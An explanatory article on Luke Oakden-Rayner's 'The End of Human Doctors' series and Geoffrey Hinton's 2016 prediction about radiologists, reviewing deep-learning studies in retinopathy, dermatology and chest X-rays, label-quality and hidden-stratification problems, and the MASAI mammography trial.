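# Luke Oakden-Rayner's "The End of Human Doctors": a forecast of AI replacing radiologists, and what happened

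## Radiologists, deep learning and the dispute of 2016

"The End of Human Doctors" is a series of blog posts from 2016 and 2017 in which Luke Oakden-Rayner, an Australian radiologist and AI researcher, asked whether, how and how fast deep learning would automate medical imaging and other medical work. Deep learning is machine learning with many-layered neural networks that learn patterns from examples rather than following hand-written rules. Many others were asking the same question. In October 2016, Geoffrey Hinton, a University of Toronto computer scientist who later won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, gave the most famous answer when he advised that people stop training radiologists.

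### From the request to the report

A radiologist is a doctor who specialises in interpreting medical images. Some also use the images to guide procedures such as biopsies. Much of the job happens before and after they look at an image. In *The Effect of AI on the Radiologist Workforce*, the Stanford radiologist Curtis Langlotz (2025) breaks the process into steps, which are easiest to follow through a single case.

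When a family doctor wants a CT scan (a stack of cross-sectional X-ray images) for a patient with a persistent cough, someone has to decide whether CT is the right test. The radiologist reads the patient's history and the reason for the request, then picks a protocol, meaning the settings for how much of the body to cover, how thin the slices should be and whether to inject a dye. A technologist runs the scanner, and software turns the raw signals into images. The radiologist then looks for anything abnormal, measures it, ranks the possible explanations and writes a report for the doctor. If the scan shows something urgent and unexpected, the radiologist calls the doctor.

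The share of a radiologist's day spent reading images matters a good deal to the dispute, but there is little data on it. Langlotz averaged two observational studies, one of 14 radiologists in three Canadian hospitals and the other centred on a single neuroradiology fellow. Performing and interpreting imaging studies took 66.7% of their time, choosing protocols 5.5%, talking to technologists, nurses and other doctors about 11%, and talking to patients 0.2%. The economist Joshua Gans, drawing on an article by Deena Mousa, puts diagnosis at only about a third of a radiologist's time. Part of the gap is probably due to definitions, because Langlotz's largest category combines hands-on procedures with reading. Either way, reading is the largest single task, but radiologists also do a fair amount of other work.

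### Why scans looked like the easy case

Radiology departments had already gone digital by 2016. Their archives stored each scan as a grid of numbers, along with an expert's written report of what it showed. Deep learning is well suited to such pairs. A neural network takes in the numbers and produces a score for a finding such as "nodule present". A training procedure compares the score with the answer from the report and slightly adjusts the network's internal weights to reduce the error. After many thousands of scans, the network can detect nodules without anyone having programmed in a description of what they look like.

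Deep learning had just had great success with ordinary photographs. In ImageNet, an annual visual recognition competition, computers had lagged behind people until developers switched to deep learning, and then quickly overtook them. Radiology looked like the same problem with higher stakes. *Premature Autopsy*, in The Pennsylvania Gazette, describes the temptation to see it as matching a pattern of dots to a known list of diseases.

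A radiology report records a radiologist's opinion in free text, so a network trained on reports learns to reproduce radiologists' opinions. To show that the network outperforms radiologists, a developer needs an independent source for the correct diagnosis, such as a biopsy.

Developers also need a test set, a group of cases that they keep out of training and use to measure how well the model performs. Two numbers usually summarise the result. Sensitivity is the share of people with a disease whom a test correctly flags. Specificity is the share of people without the disease whom the test correctly clears. Suppose 50 of 1,000 patients have lung cancer. If the software flags 45 of those 50, its sensitivity is 90%. If it clears 855 of the other 950, its specificity is also 90%. Even with both figures at 90%, 95 of the 140 people it flags do not have lung cancer, and someone has to work out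 which ones they are.

The best early evidence that a network could beat doctors on both sensitivity and specificity came from dermatology. In March 2017, users of the radiology news site AuntMinnie were discussing a magazine feature about Stanford researchers who had compared a network with dermatologists on a test set of roughly two thousand images with biopsy-proven diagnoses. In almost every test, the network missed fewer melanomas and raised fewer false alarms.

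A result like that concerns task automation, in which a machine does one part of a job, such as finding nodules on a chest scan. Job replacement means that an occupation employs fewer people because machines do its work. Task automation can happen without job replacement, and economists have a standard explanation, which the review *Artificial intelligence, machine learning and health systems* applies to radiology, borrowing from Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo. Automation has a displacement effect, as machines take over what they do better. It also has a productivity effect, because the work gets cheaper and the savings pay for more of the tasks that machines cannot do, including new ones. Which effect is larger is an empirical question that accuracy on a test set cannot answer.

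### Toronto, 27 October 2016

Hinton made the remark at "Machine Learning and the Market for Intelligence", a conference held by the Creative Destruction Lab, a start-up programme, at the University of Toronto's Rotman School of Management. He shared the stage with three other machine learning pioneers, Yoshua Bengio, Richard Sutton and Ruslan Salakhutdinov. He compared working radiologists to the cartoon coyote who has already run off the cliff but has not yet looked down. "People should stop training radiologists now," he said. He thought it "just completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, because it would get far more experience. He then added a hedge that retellings often omit: "It might be 10 years, but we've got plenty of radiologists already."

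Gans, who was in the audience, remembers no pushback from the panel and found the argument compelling at the time. The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton's wildly overconfident AI prediction failed* notes that Sutton nods along in the video.

Gans separates Hinton's prediction from his prescription, and the prediction can be divided further into one about performance and one about jobs. Hinton predicted that deep learning would read scans better than radiologists by 2021, or perhaps 2026, and he advised against training new radiologists. He never quite stated the prediction about jobs, but he implied it with the coyote in mid-air, which stands for people who already have the job. Later retellings made it explicit, such as Fortune (2026), which described Hinton as declaring that AI would soon kill the profession.

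Of Hinton's claims, only the one about performance fell within his expertise, and the case for it was strong. A radiologist learns from the scans one person can view in a career, while a network can learn from hundreds of thousands of images and keep improving as more arrive. In a later interview, the University of Toronto's *A recipe to save lives*, Hinton gave consistency as another advantage. When several radiologists track an irregular tumour over some months, one may record 1.9 cm and the next may measure along a different line, so the differences in measurement can hide real growth. Software would at least measure the same way each time. Hinton also answered the complaint that nobody can see why a network reaches its verdict. He wrote a "2" on a piece of paper, asked what made it a two, and said he could produce a two without any of the features people name. Radiologists can't fully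 explain their judgements either, and patients trust them anyway.

The argument from experience holds only where the examples exist. Gans notes that for many questions a radiologist faces, there are far fewer well-labelled images than a network needs. Large amounts of data exist for common findings but not for rare ones.

Hinton's advice looks less reckless given how long radiologists train. An American radiologist spends four years in medical school, one in general medicine, four in radiology residency and one or two in a fellowship, according to a resident writing in The New Republic. A student who entered medical school in the autumn of 2016 would finish in 2026 or 2027, at or beyond the far end of Hinton's range. If machines were going to take over by then, warning students early was kind. If that took longer, the radiologists already working would cover the gap, which is presumably why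 Hinton said there were plenty.

But that last step wrongly treats the two possible mistakes as equally minor. Training too many radiologists would force some of them to retrain, whereas training none for five years would, if the forecast failed, leave a shortage that took a decade to fill. The advice was also sound only if reading scans was more or less the whole job and the number of scans stayed about the same, neither of which followed from the claim about performance.

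### Others who saw it coming

Others made forecasts similar to Hinton's. A month earlier, the physicians Ziad Obermeyer and Ezekiel Emanuel had argued in *Predicting the Future* (2016), an essay in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, that algorithms, rather than large data sets as such, would transform medicine. They wrote that machine learning would "displace much of the work of radiologists" and of other doctors who interpret digitised images. Their claim was about tasks and was more careful than Hinton's. The trade publication AuntMinnie picked it up at once in *Will machine learning turn radiologists into losers?* (2016). The AI researcher Andrew Ng went further, telling *The Economist* that AI would replace radiologists before it replaced their executive assistants.

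Some medical students took the predictions seriously. According to *Interventional radiology and artificial intelligence in radiology*, a study of student attitudes, radiology fell from the most popular specialty among new French residents in 2012 to the seventh most popular in 2017. The study links the fall to the promotion of AI, but two data points can't establish that, and the first predates most of the excitement about AI. Still, more than a third of the students in the study saw AI as a threat to radiologists, and the New Republic's resident knows at least a few people who chose other careers because of the predictions.

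### What radiologists said back

Exactly one month after the Toronto panel, Keith Dreyer of Massachusetts General Hospital gave a plenary lecture at the annual meeting of the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA). Dreyer disputed little about the technology. RSNA's *Evolution of Machine Learning Will Strengthen Radiology* (2016) reports that he thought machine intelligence might surpass that of all humans combined in about 2029, and that he expected software to help produce precise reports "for all body parts and all examinations" soon. He disagreed about what this would mean for radiologists. His model was Garry Kasparov, who lost to a chess computer in 1997 and then took the machine's approach into his own game. Dreyer expected radiologists to become "centaur diagnosticians", half human and half machine, which would let them see and do more.

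Dreyer used lung nodules to illustrate the size of the opportunity. More than 9 million Americans were eligible for lung cancer screening, yet nodules made up only a small fraction of what radiologists find. That small fraction also shows how much less a good nodule detector does than a radiologist. A chest scan ordered for a cough may show a nodule, but it may also show a broken rib, a clot or a problem at the top of the liver, and the person who signs the report is responsible for all of it. John Mongan, a radiologist and AI expert at the University of California, San Francisco, later told The Pennsylvania Gazette that the forecasters "understood computer vision but didn't really understand radiology".

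Hinton's warning prompted the heads of the Mayo Clinic's radiology department to convene a group on the technology. In *A.I. Was Coming for Radiologists’ Jobs. So Far, They’re Just More Efficient* (Lohr, 2025), the department's chair, Matthew Callstrom, said they had not expected AI to replace them: "We knew how hard it is and all that is involved." According to Lohr, the work includes advising surgeons and other doctors and working out what a suspicious patch of tissue means given a patient's history. The patient's notes alone may determine whether the same patch calls for a biopsy or no action. A 2019 review, *Artificial intelligence, machine learning, computer-aided diagnosis, and radiomics*, similarly suggested that software might completely take over simple examinations, such as judging a child's bone age from an X-ray, while doctors would continue to check results and relate them to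 the patient.

In their book *Prediction Machines*, Gans and his co-authors reached a similar view from economics. They listed five roles that would stay with people in the short and medium term, including choosing the image, interpreting the machine's output and overruling it using information it lacks. But they cautioned that the people in these roles might not be radiologists, a point the radiologists' own replies tended to leave out. Other specialists might take over the roles, or a new occupation might, such as a combined radiologist and pathologist.

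### Hinton's revisions

Hinton has returned to the subject several times, with changing explanations. In 2023 Hinton estimated that deep learning would match radiologists in another 10 to 15 years. In May 2025, with radiologists still in high demand, Hinton told Lohr by email that the 2016 remark had been too broad. Hinton said it was meant to cover only image analysis, which had not been made clear, and that it was wrong about the timing but not the direction. Hinton added that within a few years "a combination of A.I. and a radiologist" would interpret most medical images. That describes assistive AI, software whose output a doctor reviews before it affects a patient. Autonomous AI, which issues a result without a doctor reading the image, is a much bigger threat to jobs.

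Two months later, in the interview *Are we creating alien beings?* (Digital Watch, 2025), Hinton said he had expected AI to read most images by about 2021 "with radiologists just checking up on them". He said he was wrong by "about a factor of three", partly because he had underestimated how conservative the medical profession is. Tripling his five-year forecast from 2016 would give 2031, but Hinton declined to commit to that year when the interviewer named it.

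The narrower reading fits some of the original words, since deep learning doing "better than radiologists" could well refer to image analysis. It is harder to reconcile with the coyote comparison or the advice to stop training radiologists. If radiologists were going to check every image and keep the rest of their work, there was no obvious reason to stop training them. The claim "right direction, wrong timing" is also almost impossible to disprove, and the New Republic's resident complained in 2024 that such predictions can always be updated.

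Hinton conceded more in his most recent account, a June 2026 interview in Big Technology's *He Predicted AI Would Wipe Out Radiologists* (2026). He called the forecast "a bad prediction" and gave two reasons, neither of which involved cautious doctors. First, demand for health care is elastic, so doctors order more scans when reading them gets cheaper. If AI cut the reading time per scan by a third while the number of scans rose by half, radiologists would spend as many hours reading as before (⅔ × 1.5 = 1). Second, Hinton had the wrong picture of the job. He had based it on a former student with a medical degree who "didn't particularly like people" and had taken a job that consisted only of interpreting scans.

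These reasons are better than the earlier ones because they challenge the inference from AI's performance to the loss of radiologists' jobs. A profession that is slow to change only delays replacement, whereas elastic demand can prevent it, at least while a human has to be involved in each scan. Hinton doesn't expect that requirement to last. He still thinks AI will end up reading nearly all scans, with radiologists consulted on a few tricky ones, which is effectively autonomous AI. Radiologists would keep their other work, and he gives the example of discussing treatment with patients. But in the figures Langlotz collected, all conversation with patients takes up 0.2% of a radiologist's time, so the other work would have to be mostly something else. When the interviewer asked whether there would be more or fewer radiologists in the end, Hinton said he didn't know for sure.

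## The argument and timelines of the series

Oakden-Rayner was a radiologist and Fellow of the Royal Australian and New Zealand College of Radiology who also built AI systems to analyse medical images as a PhD candidate at the University of Adelaide, according to The Conversation's contributor profile, *Luke Oakden-Rayner*. The resulting thesis, *Closing the implementation gap in pre-deployment medical AI study design* (Oakden-Rayner, 2022), lists papers from 2017 on predicting deaths from chest CT scans among its publications. The series appeared on Oakden-Rayner's popular blog about medical AI.

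Two instalments can be matched to their subjects with confidence. On 14 June 2017, Links Medicus' *The End of Human Doctors* (2017), an entry in a digest of medical news, listed Parts 1 and 2 of "The Bleeding Edge of Medical AI Research", with a link to Google's study of diabetic eye disease beside Part 1 and Stanford's study of skin cancer beside Part 2. The entry doesn't include either post's conclusions. The best evidence of Oakden-Rayner's reasoning is an earlier blog post, dated 27 November 2016, which Quartz quoted. The post deals with the same question, though Quartz doesn't identify it as part of the series.

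Neither source attributes to Oakden-Rayner a year by which machines would replace doctors, or a probability that they would. The series may have contained such forecasts, but these two sources establish only the standard of evidence he applied and whether the two studies met it.

### The post of 27 November 2016

In the post, Oakden-Rayner argued at some length that a machine had yet to outperform a doctor in "any task that is relevant to actual medical practice". A few sentences later he retracted this because Google's study had just appeared, writing, "While I was writing this, literally this last paragraph, it became untrue."

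The original claim requires the machine to do better than a doctor, and to do so at a task doctors are actually asked to do. The second condition rules out a lot. For example, a researcher can collect scans that show either one disease or nothing at all, train a network to separate them and report excellent accuracy, but no radiologist is given scans sorted that way.

Screening for diabetic retinopathy is different because a machine that does the narrow task well has done a complete piece of medical work. Diabetes can damage the small blood vessels of the retina and eventually cause blindness, and treatment works best before the patient notices anything. Screening programmes therefore photograph the retinas of people with diabetes, and someone decides from each photograph whether the patient needs to see a specialist, which is the decision the machine would make instead.

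The claim Oakden-Rayner gave up was about performance at a task at the time. It was not a forecast and had no direct implications for how many doctors would have jobs.

### Google's retinopathy study

Gulshan, Peng and colleagues published the study in *JAMA* in 2016 as *Development and Validation of a Deep Learning Algorithm for Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy*. The Incidental Economist's *Screening by artificial intelligence and future health care* reprints the abstract. The team started with a network that had already learned to sort everyday photographs, so it could already pick out edges, colours and textures, and retrained it on 128,175 retinal images. A panel of 54 American ophthalmologists and senior trainees had graded each image three to seven times over about eight months in 2015.

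According to Quartz, Oakden-Rayner thought the work was so good because Google had paid for good data. The amount of grading supports his view. Each image was graded at least three times, which makes a minimum of about 385,000 gradings, or an average of more than 7,000 for each doctor on the panel. The network's design and the collection of everyday photographs were public, so the labels were the part that a competitor could not simply download.

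The team used two test sets, EyePACS-1 (9,963 images from 4,997 patients) and Messidor-2 (1,748 images from 874 patients). At least seven ophthalmologists graded each set for "referable" disease, meaning moderate or worse retinopathy, swelling at the centre of the retina, or both. Their majority verdict counted as the correct answer.

The network produces a score between 0 and 1, and someone has to choose the score above which a patient gets referred. A high threshold produces few false alarms but misses more disease, and a low threshold does the opposite. Gulshan and colleagues reported one of each:

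| Test set | Threshold chosen for | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| EyePACS-1 | few false alarms | 90.3% | 98.1% |
| EyePACS-1 | few missed cases | 97.5% | 93.4% |
| Messidor-2 | few false alarms | 87.0% | 98.5% |
| Messidor-2 | few missed cases | 96.1% | 93.9% |

About 7.8% of the gradable images in EyePACS-1 showed referable disease, or 78 in every 1,000. With the high threshold, the network finds 70 of those 78 and raises about 18 false alarms among the other 922. With the low threshold, it finds 76 but raises about 61 false alarms. Which threshold is better depends on how harmful a missed case is compared with an unnecessary appointment, which the network doesn't measure.

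### Did it outperform the doctors?

Quartz described the accuracy as on a par with medical professionals, which is a weaker claim than Oakden-Rayner's retraction implies. How it compares with doctors depends on which doctors one picks.

AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy* averaged the results of 14 ophthalmologists from several studies and got a sensitivity of 82% and a specificity of 95%. On the same 1,000 images, a doctor with those figures would miss 14 patients and raise 46 false alarms, while the network with its high threshold would miss 8 and raise 18. The comparison is rough because the ophthalmologists did not all look at the same photographs.

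The eight ophthalmologists who graded EyePACS-1 did look at the same photographs, and the network's margin over them was smaller. When Google announced the study, it reported an F-score of 0.95 for the network and a median of 0.91 for the eight doctors. The F-score combines missed cases and false alarms into a single number, with a maximum of 1. The design probably favoured the doctors a little, because the team had picked them for grading consistently and counted each doctor's own vote towards the majority verdict used to mark that doctor. I think the network was slightly better than good ophthalmologists at this one decision, which is enough to make Oakden-Rayner's sentence untrue.

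Most screening guidelines set a less demanding standard, recommending 80% sensitivity and specificity. EURETINA, the European society of retina specialists, stressed that the network was well beyond this. But according to AI Impacts, the first program to detect the disease automatically dates from 1996 and reached 88.4% sensitivity and 83.5% specificity, so it would have met that standard too. The progress over the next twenty years was mostly in reducing false alarms. At the 1996 program's specificity, there would be about 152 false alarms in the same 1,000 images, more than eight times as many as with Google's high threshold.

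Rahimy and Karth, in *Deep Learning to Detect Diabetic Retinopathy*, introduced the study to fellow eye doctors by recalling that DeepMind's AlphaGo had beaten the Go champion Lee Sedol earlier that year. The comparison is natural but a bit misleading, because the winner in Go is determined by the rules, while a vote among ophthalmologists determined who had the disease in this study. If most of them missed a subtle sign that the network detected, the network's answer was counted as an error.

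Gulshan and colleagues made clear that their network checked for diabetic retinopathy and swelling of the central retina and could miss other eye diseases in the same photograph. They wrote that it did not replace a full eye examination, which also covers things like vision and eye pressure. They also left open whether using it in a clinic would improve care. Oakden-Rayner later made a similar complaint about headline-grabbing medical AI papers in general, saying they were controlled experiments that didn't show how a system would perform on real patients.

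### Stanford's skin cancer study

Part 2 concerned *Dermatologist-level classification of skin cancer with deep neural networks*, which Esteva, Kuprel and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2017. Their method was much the same. They took a network trained on about 1.28 million everyday photographs and retrained it on 129,450 skin images covering 2,032 diseases.

The team divided the diseases into 757 narrow classes and trained the network on those, rather than only on "cancer" and "not cancer". For each new image, the network assigned a probability to every class, and the team added up the probabilities of the malignant classes. If the network gave 30% to one type of melanoma, 25% to another and 45% to a harmless mole, the total for cancer would be 55%, even though the mole was the most likely single class.

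In the first kind of test, the network sorted images into three broad groups (benign growths, malignant growths, and conditions that are not growths, mostly inflammation) and was right 72.1% of the time, compared with about 66% for two dermatologists. In the second kind, which used nine groups, the gap almost disappeared. The network was right 55.4% of the time, and the dermatologists 53.3% and 55.0%.

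The headlines were about the second kind of test. The team used images of growths that a biopsy had already identified, so doctors were not marked against other doctors' opinions. The three comparisons were between common skin cancers and a harmless growth that resembles them, between melanomas and ordinary moles, and between melanomas and moles seen through a dermatoscope, a magnifying instrument held against the skin. For each image, 21 to 25 dermatologists chose either to biopsy or treat the growth or to reassure the patient.

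The network scored an area under the curve of 0.96, 0.94 and 0.91 on the three comparisons. The area under the curve is the chance that a randomly chosen cancer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless growth, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Most individual dermatologists fell below the network's curve, which means that at some threshold the network would have matched their sensitivity with fewer false alarms.

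The finding stands, but the magazine feature discussed on AuntMinnie overstates how many images the dermatologists judged. It describes 25 dermatologists competing with the network on roughly 2,000 images, when they judged 376 across the three comparisons, about a fifth as many. The larger figure comes from a separate check in which the network alone classified 1,942 images and its accuracy held up.

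Links Medicus doesn't record what Oakden-Rayner concluded from the study. By the standard from November 2016, the result is weaker than Google's, even with its better reference standard. The network clearly did better than most of the dermatologists, but it is less clear whether the task was relevant to practice. The task was to decide from one photograph whether a growth was a melanoma or a mole, with no other possible diagnoses. In a clinic, other diagnoses are possible, and a dermatologist looks over the whole body, asks whether a spot has changed, and can touch it. The test images also came from growths that a doctor had already found worth a biopsy, so the hardest part of the job, noticing the suspicious spot among many, was already done. Esteva and colleagues said that the method still needed testing in a clinic, on the full range of growths that doctors see.

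### From eyes and skin to radiology

Neither study involved a radiologist. Both used single colour photographs, and extending their results to radiology was an inference. Quartz made that inference at once, calling radiology a likely next target because others could now copy the technique.

Suitable labels for radiology were harder to get than Google's technique was to copy. Retinopathy has an agreed grading scale, and a doctor can grade a photograph quickly. A chest CT has hundreds of slices and is read for many possible findings. To repeat Google's approach, a developer would need doctors to label a vast number of scans for every finding that matters, although one reader could mark several findings at a time. A disease present in one scan in 10,000 would appear only about 13 times in a collection as large as Google's, far too few to train on. If Oakden-Rayner was right that good data explained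 Google's success, the lack of it would be the main thing slowing the automation of radiology, and it would slow some tasks far more than others.

Regulation was the other obstacle discussed at the time. Quartz expected clinical trials to come before any real diagnoses, and reported that Google was already working with the US Food and Drug Administration to plan them. But the only obstacle Quartz attributes to Oakden-Rayner is data, which affects how soon a machine can do a task. Regulation, cost and public trust matter mostly afterwards, when the machine can do the task and someone has to decide whether to let it.

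### The two forecasts compared

Hinton and Oakden-Rayner made different kinds of claims about the same technology within a month of each other. Hinton predicted that deep learning would read scans better than radiologists, and drew a conclusion about careers. Oakden-Rayner's documented claim was that a machine had, as of that week, beaten doctors at one real task. The series title is not itself a forecast, though it goes much further than either claim because it covers all doctors.

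Hinton also gave a timeframe of five years, or perhaps ten. Neither Quartz nor Links Medicus reports a date from Oakden-Rayner, so they don't show whether the series was more cautious or more aggressive than Hinton about timing. Readers can check whether Hinton's forecast came true on time, but they can check Oakden-Rayner's retraction only against the *JAMA* paper, which supports it.

Hinton and Oakden-Rayner were closer in confidence than one might expect. Hinton found the outcome obvious, while Oakden-Rayner was "convinced" of the opposite about the present, then dropped that view on seeing one good study. Hinton argued from the general principle that a machine can see far more examples than a person, so he didn't need any particular result. Oakden-Rayner waited for a result, which is a safer way to avoid being wrong but gives very little warning. "No machine has done this yet" was a reasonable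 summary of the evidence when Oakden-Rayner began the post, but it was out of date before the post was finished. Radiologists who took comfort from what machines couldn't yet do also risked having the evidence change that quickly.

Some later writers think Hinton's confidence has been exaggerated. *Radiology Automation Does Not Generalize to Other Jobs* objects to the account in which Hinton confidently predicted that AI would replace radiologists and was wrong. It also argues that several features of radiology make it a poor guide to other occupations. If so, success with retinas and moles was probably a poor guide to radiology too.

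The clearest contrast is that Hinton told people to stop training radiologists, while Quartz and Links Medicus record no career advice from Oakden-Rayner. A first-year radiology resident in Portugal who was having second thoughts about the specialty asked Siegel and Schilling whether the job would shrink to validating results that a machine had already prepared. They replied in *Rest assured, you are safe from artificial intelligence*. The *JAMA* study could not have settled the question, because it measured how well a network made one decision about one photograph, and the resident was asking about the next thirty years of work.

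## The author's later work and how well AI now reads scans

From late 2017, much of Oakden-Rayner's work was about how a network can beat doctors on a test set and still do badly in a clinic. Some of it appears under the name Lauren Oakden-Rayner.

### The ChestX-ray14 labels

In 2017 the US National Institutes of Health released ChestX-ray14, a set of 112,120 chest X-rays from 30,805 patients. Software labelled the X-rays using the radiologists' original reports, not the images themselves. It searched the reports for words linked to 14 findings and was designed to skip sentences that ruled a finding out.

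Oakden-Rayner did look at them, and published a blog post about the dataset's problems on 18 December 2017. *Big data, artificial intelligence, and structured reporting* reproduces a figure from the post that shows X-rays labelled "atelectasis" (partial collapse of a lung), with red boxes around the mislabelled ones. For the formal version, *Exploring large scale public medical image datasets* (2019), Oakden-Rayner checked 50 images for each label, using two rules. Under the generous rule, a label was right if the image could plausibly show the finding. The stricter rule was closer to how radiologists report in practice. The table gives the share of images labelled correctly.

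| Label | Dataset team's estimate | Generous rule | Stricter rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart | 100% | 70% | 52% |
| Atelectasis | 99% | 80% | 50% |
| Nodule | 96% | 76% | 64% |
| Pneumonia | 66% | 60% | 50% |
| Emphysema | none given | 14% | 10% |
| Normal | 87% | 76% | 62% |

With 50 images per label, each percentage could easily be off by about 13 points, and all of them depend on one radiologist's judgment. Chance could explain the small gap for pneumonia under the generous rule, but not the gap for enlarged hearts.

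The emphysema figure arose because the software didn't distinguish emphysema, a lung disease, from "subcutaneous emphysema", which is air trapped under the skin. The other errors are harder to fix because the software mostly read the reports correctly, but the reports were incomplete. For example, a radiologist may write "no change compared to previous" without listing what they saw in the image.

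Testing can also miss the harm done by bad labels. If the same software labels both the training and test images, a network that has learned the software's mistakes is marked correct when it repeats them, so it can score well on the test and still do poorly on patients.

### CheXNet

Pranav Rajpurkar and colleagues at Stanford used these labels to train CheXNet, a 121-layer network. They reported in *CheXNet* (2017) that it detected pneumonia better than practising radiologists. Andrew Ng, one of the team, suggested on Twitter that radiologists should worry about their jobs, according to Practical Patient Care.

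The team compared CheXNet with doctors on a separate test set that four radiologists had labelled by eye, which avoided the problem of repeated mistakes. All the F-scores were low compared with the median of 0.91 for the eight eye doctors in Google's study. Radiologists got between 0.35 and 0.44 when marked against other radiologists' labels, and the original ChestX-ray14 labels got 0.288. CheXNet beat the radiologists' average, but the radiologists often disagreed with each other, probably because pneumonia is hard to tell from other cloudy patches on an X-ray without knowing anything else about the patient.

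A network could beat radiologists after training on labels worse than theirs because random labeling errors tend to cancel out over 100,000 images, so the network can end up more accurate than its labels. This doesn't work for errors that follow a pattern, like the emphysema ones.

Radiologists objected at the time that doctors diagnose pneumonia from a range of information, not just the X-ray. Oakden-Rayner reviewed CheXNet in January 2018 and didn't blame the Stanford team for the confusion, since they had chosen their terms carefully. But by the standard in the November 2016 post, CheXNet was a weaker result than Google's, because a chest X-ray alone is often not enough to diagnose pneumonia.

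### Hidden stratification

Even with perfect labels, good average accuracy can conceal poor accuracy on an important subgroup of cases, a problem called hidden stratification. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) found an example in the ChestX-ray14 dataset, which they reported in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*.

A pneumothorax is a lung that has collapsed because air has leaked into the space around it. It can be fatal, and the usual treatment is a chest drain, a tube that lets the air out. About 80% of the pneumothorax X-rays in the test set showed a chest drain, so doctors had already treated those patients.

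Suppose 100 patients have a pneumothorax, 80 with a chest drain and 20 without. A program that recognised only drains would flag the 80 and miss the 20, giving it a sensitivity of 80%. Its specificity would also be high if few patients without a pneumothorax had drains. Despite these respectable numbers, the program would be useless, because it would find only patients who already had a drain and miss everyone who still needed one.

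The real network was not that bad, but it also did worse on cases without a drain. Its area under the curve was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without. Wrong labels may explain part of the gap, because a network is penalized for giving a low score to a healthy lung labelled as having a pneumothorax. Only about 60% of the pneumothorax labels on X-rays without drains were right, and the paper describes sorting the images by drain but not correcting the diagnosis.

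The team's hip fracture example doesn't have this problem, because the labels were good. A network trained at the Royal Adelaide Hospital had a sensitivity of 98.1% on 643 fractures and missed about 12. Sensitivity was lower, at 91.1%, for the 81 fractures through the neck of the thigh bone. These were an eighth of all the fractures but accounted for about 7 of the roughly 12 misses. Sensitivity was also only 90% for the 38 fractures that Oakden-Rayner had marked as subtle, presumably the ones where a doctor would most want help.

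Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tried several ways of finding such subgroups. A radiologist can list the subgroups in advance and label them all, but this is slow and misses any that nobody thought of. A radiologist can also look for patterns in the network's mistakes, which is how the problem with missing drains was found, but a rare subgroup may not produce enough mistakes for anyone to notice a pattern.

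The third option was to let software group the images by how the network represents them internally, and then compare error rates between groups. This worked well for pneumothorax, where only 17% of the images in the high-error group had drains, compared with 84% in the low-error group. It found almost nothing on a set of bone X-rays. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that networks learn during training to ignore irrelevant differences between images, such as how a machine took them, so grouping images by internal representation may miss those differences even when they cause errors.

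### Competitions

In *AI competitions don't produce useful models* (2019), Oakden-Rayner discussed public contests in which hundreds of teams run their networks on the same test set. The organisers usually limit how often each team can submit, so that no team can win by trying many networks and keeping the luckiest. Oakden-Rayner argued that this limit doesn't help, because the teams together still try many networks and the luckiest one wins.

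The post explains the argument with coins. If you flip a fair coin 10 times, the chance of getting at least 8 heads is about 5%. If 100 people each do this, about five of them will get that result, and each of the five will think they have a special coin. The chance that at least one person gets 8 or more heads is over 99%. Likewise, if 100 equally good networks enter a competition, one of them has to come first.

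In a contest to outline pneumothoraces on X-rays, with 351 teams and about 3,200 images, the top two entries differed by 0.0014 on a scale from 0 to 1. By the post's calculation, it would take 920,000 images to show that the difference was real, or 2.6 million after allowing for the number of entries. The winner was distinguishable only from teams ranked 192nd or lower.

These numbers are too pessimistic. Oakden-Rayner added a disclaimer that the statistics were wrong, though "wrong in the right direction", and meant only to illustrate the idea. The calculation appears to treat each network as if it ran on different patients. All the networks ran on the same images, and comparing two networks image by image takes far fewer cases.

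The title also overstates the argument. If the top 191 entries are indistinguishable, the prize money went to a lucky team, but all 191 might still be good at finding pneumothoraces. The post's more worrying point is that a test set may, by chance, contain too many cases of one type. In a contest on brain haemorrhages, for example, a network that is good at detecting bleeds around the brain but poor at detecting bleeds inside it could win if the test set happened to contain mostly the first kind.

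### The thesis, and whether the forecasts changed

Oakden-Rayner gathered much of this work into a doctoral thesis, and there called the difference between test results and results on patients the "implementation gap". As a precedent from before deep learning, Oakden-Rayner cited the software that American clinics widely adopted in the 1990s and 2000s to mark suspicious spots on mammograms. Early tests were promising, but the software brought no clinical benefit and may have done harm.

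The thesis says randomised trials are the best remedy because they directly measure what happens when doctors use the software. But trials are slow and expensive, and regulators were clearing most products without them, so the thesis proposes cheaper checks, including better labels, tests on subgroups and audits of errors. All of these need human experts. The thesis also treats racial and gender disparities as a form of hidden stratification, and says they need more targeted testing than the thesis itself provides.

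None of this explicitly revises the forecasts from 2016 and 2017. Oakden-Rayner doesn't return to them in the papers on labels and hidden stratification, the competitions post, or the thesis's introduction and conclusions. His only clear retraction is still the one from November 2016, which was in the machines' favour.

In 2016 Oakden-Rayner asked whether any machine had outperformed doctors at a real task, and he accepted a good test-set result as proof. He later focused on how much such a result proves, which is usually less than the researchers hoped. The two positions are compatible, since a network can outperform doctors on a test set and still fail to help patients.

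A later post, "No Doctor Required", deals with autonomous AI. Bjarnason (2023) quotes its criticism of devices sold as "normal detectors", a name that suggests they handle only low-risk findings. The problem is presumably that software can't safely classify a scan as normal unless it can recognise everything that would make it abnormal. If it misses a rare cancer, no doctor will look at the scan.

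### The MASAI trial

The best evidence so far on the implementation gap comes from a Swedish trial, Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI), which randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of two kinds of breast screening between April 2021 and December 2022. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram, which is standard in Sweden. In the other group, software first gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows* explains that one radiologist read mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

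The main outcome was the number of interval cancers, meaning cancers that screening didn't find and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, *The Lancet*, January 2026) reported 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.65 to 1.18, so the true effect could be anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more.

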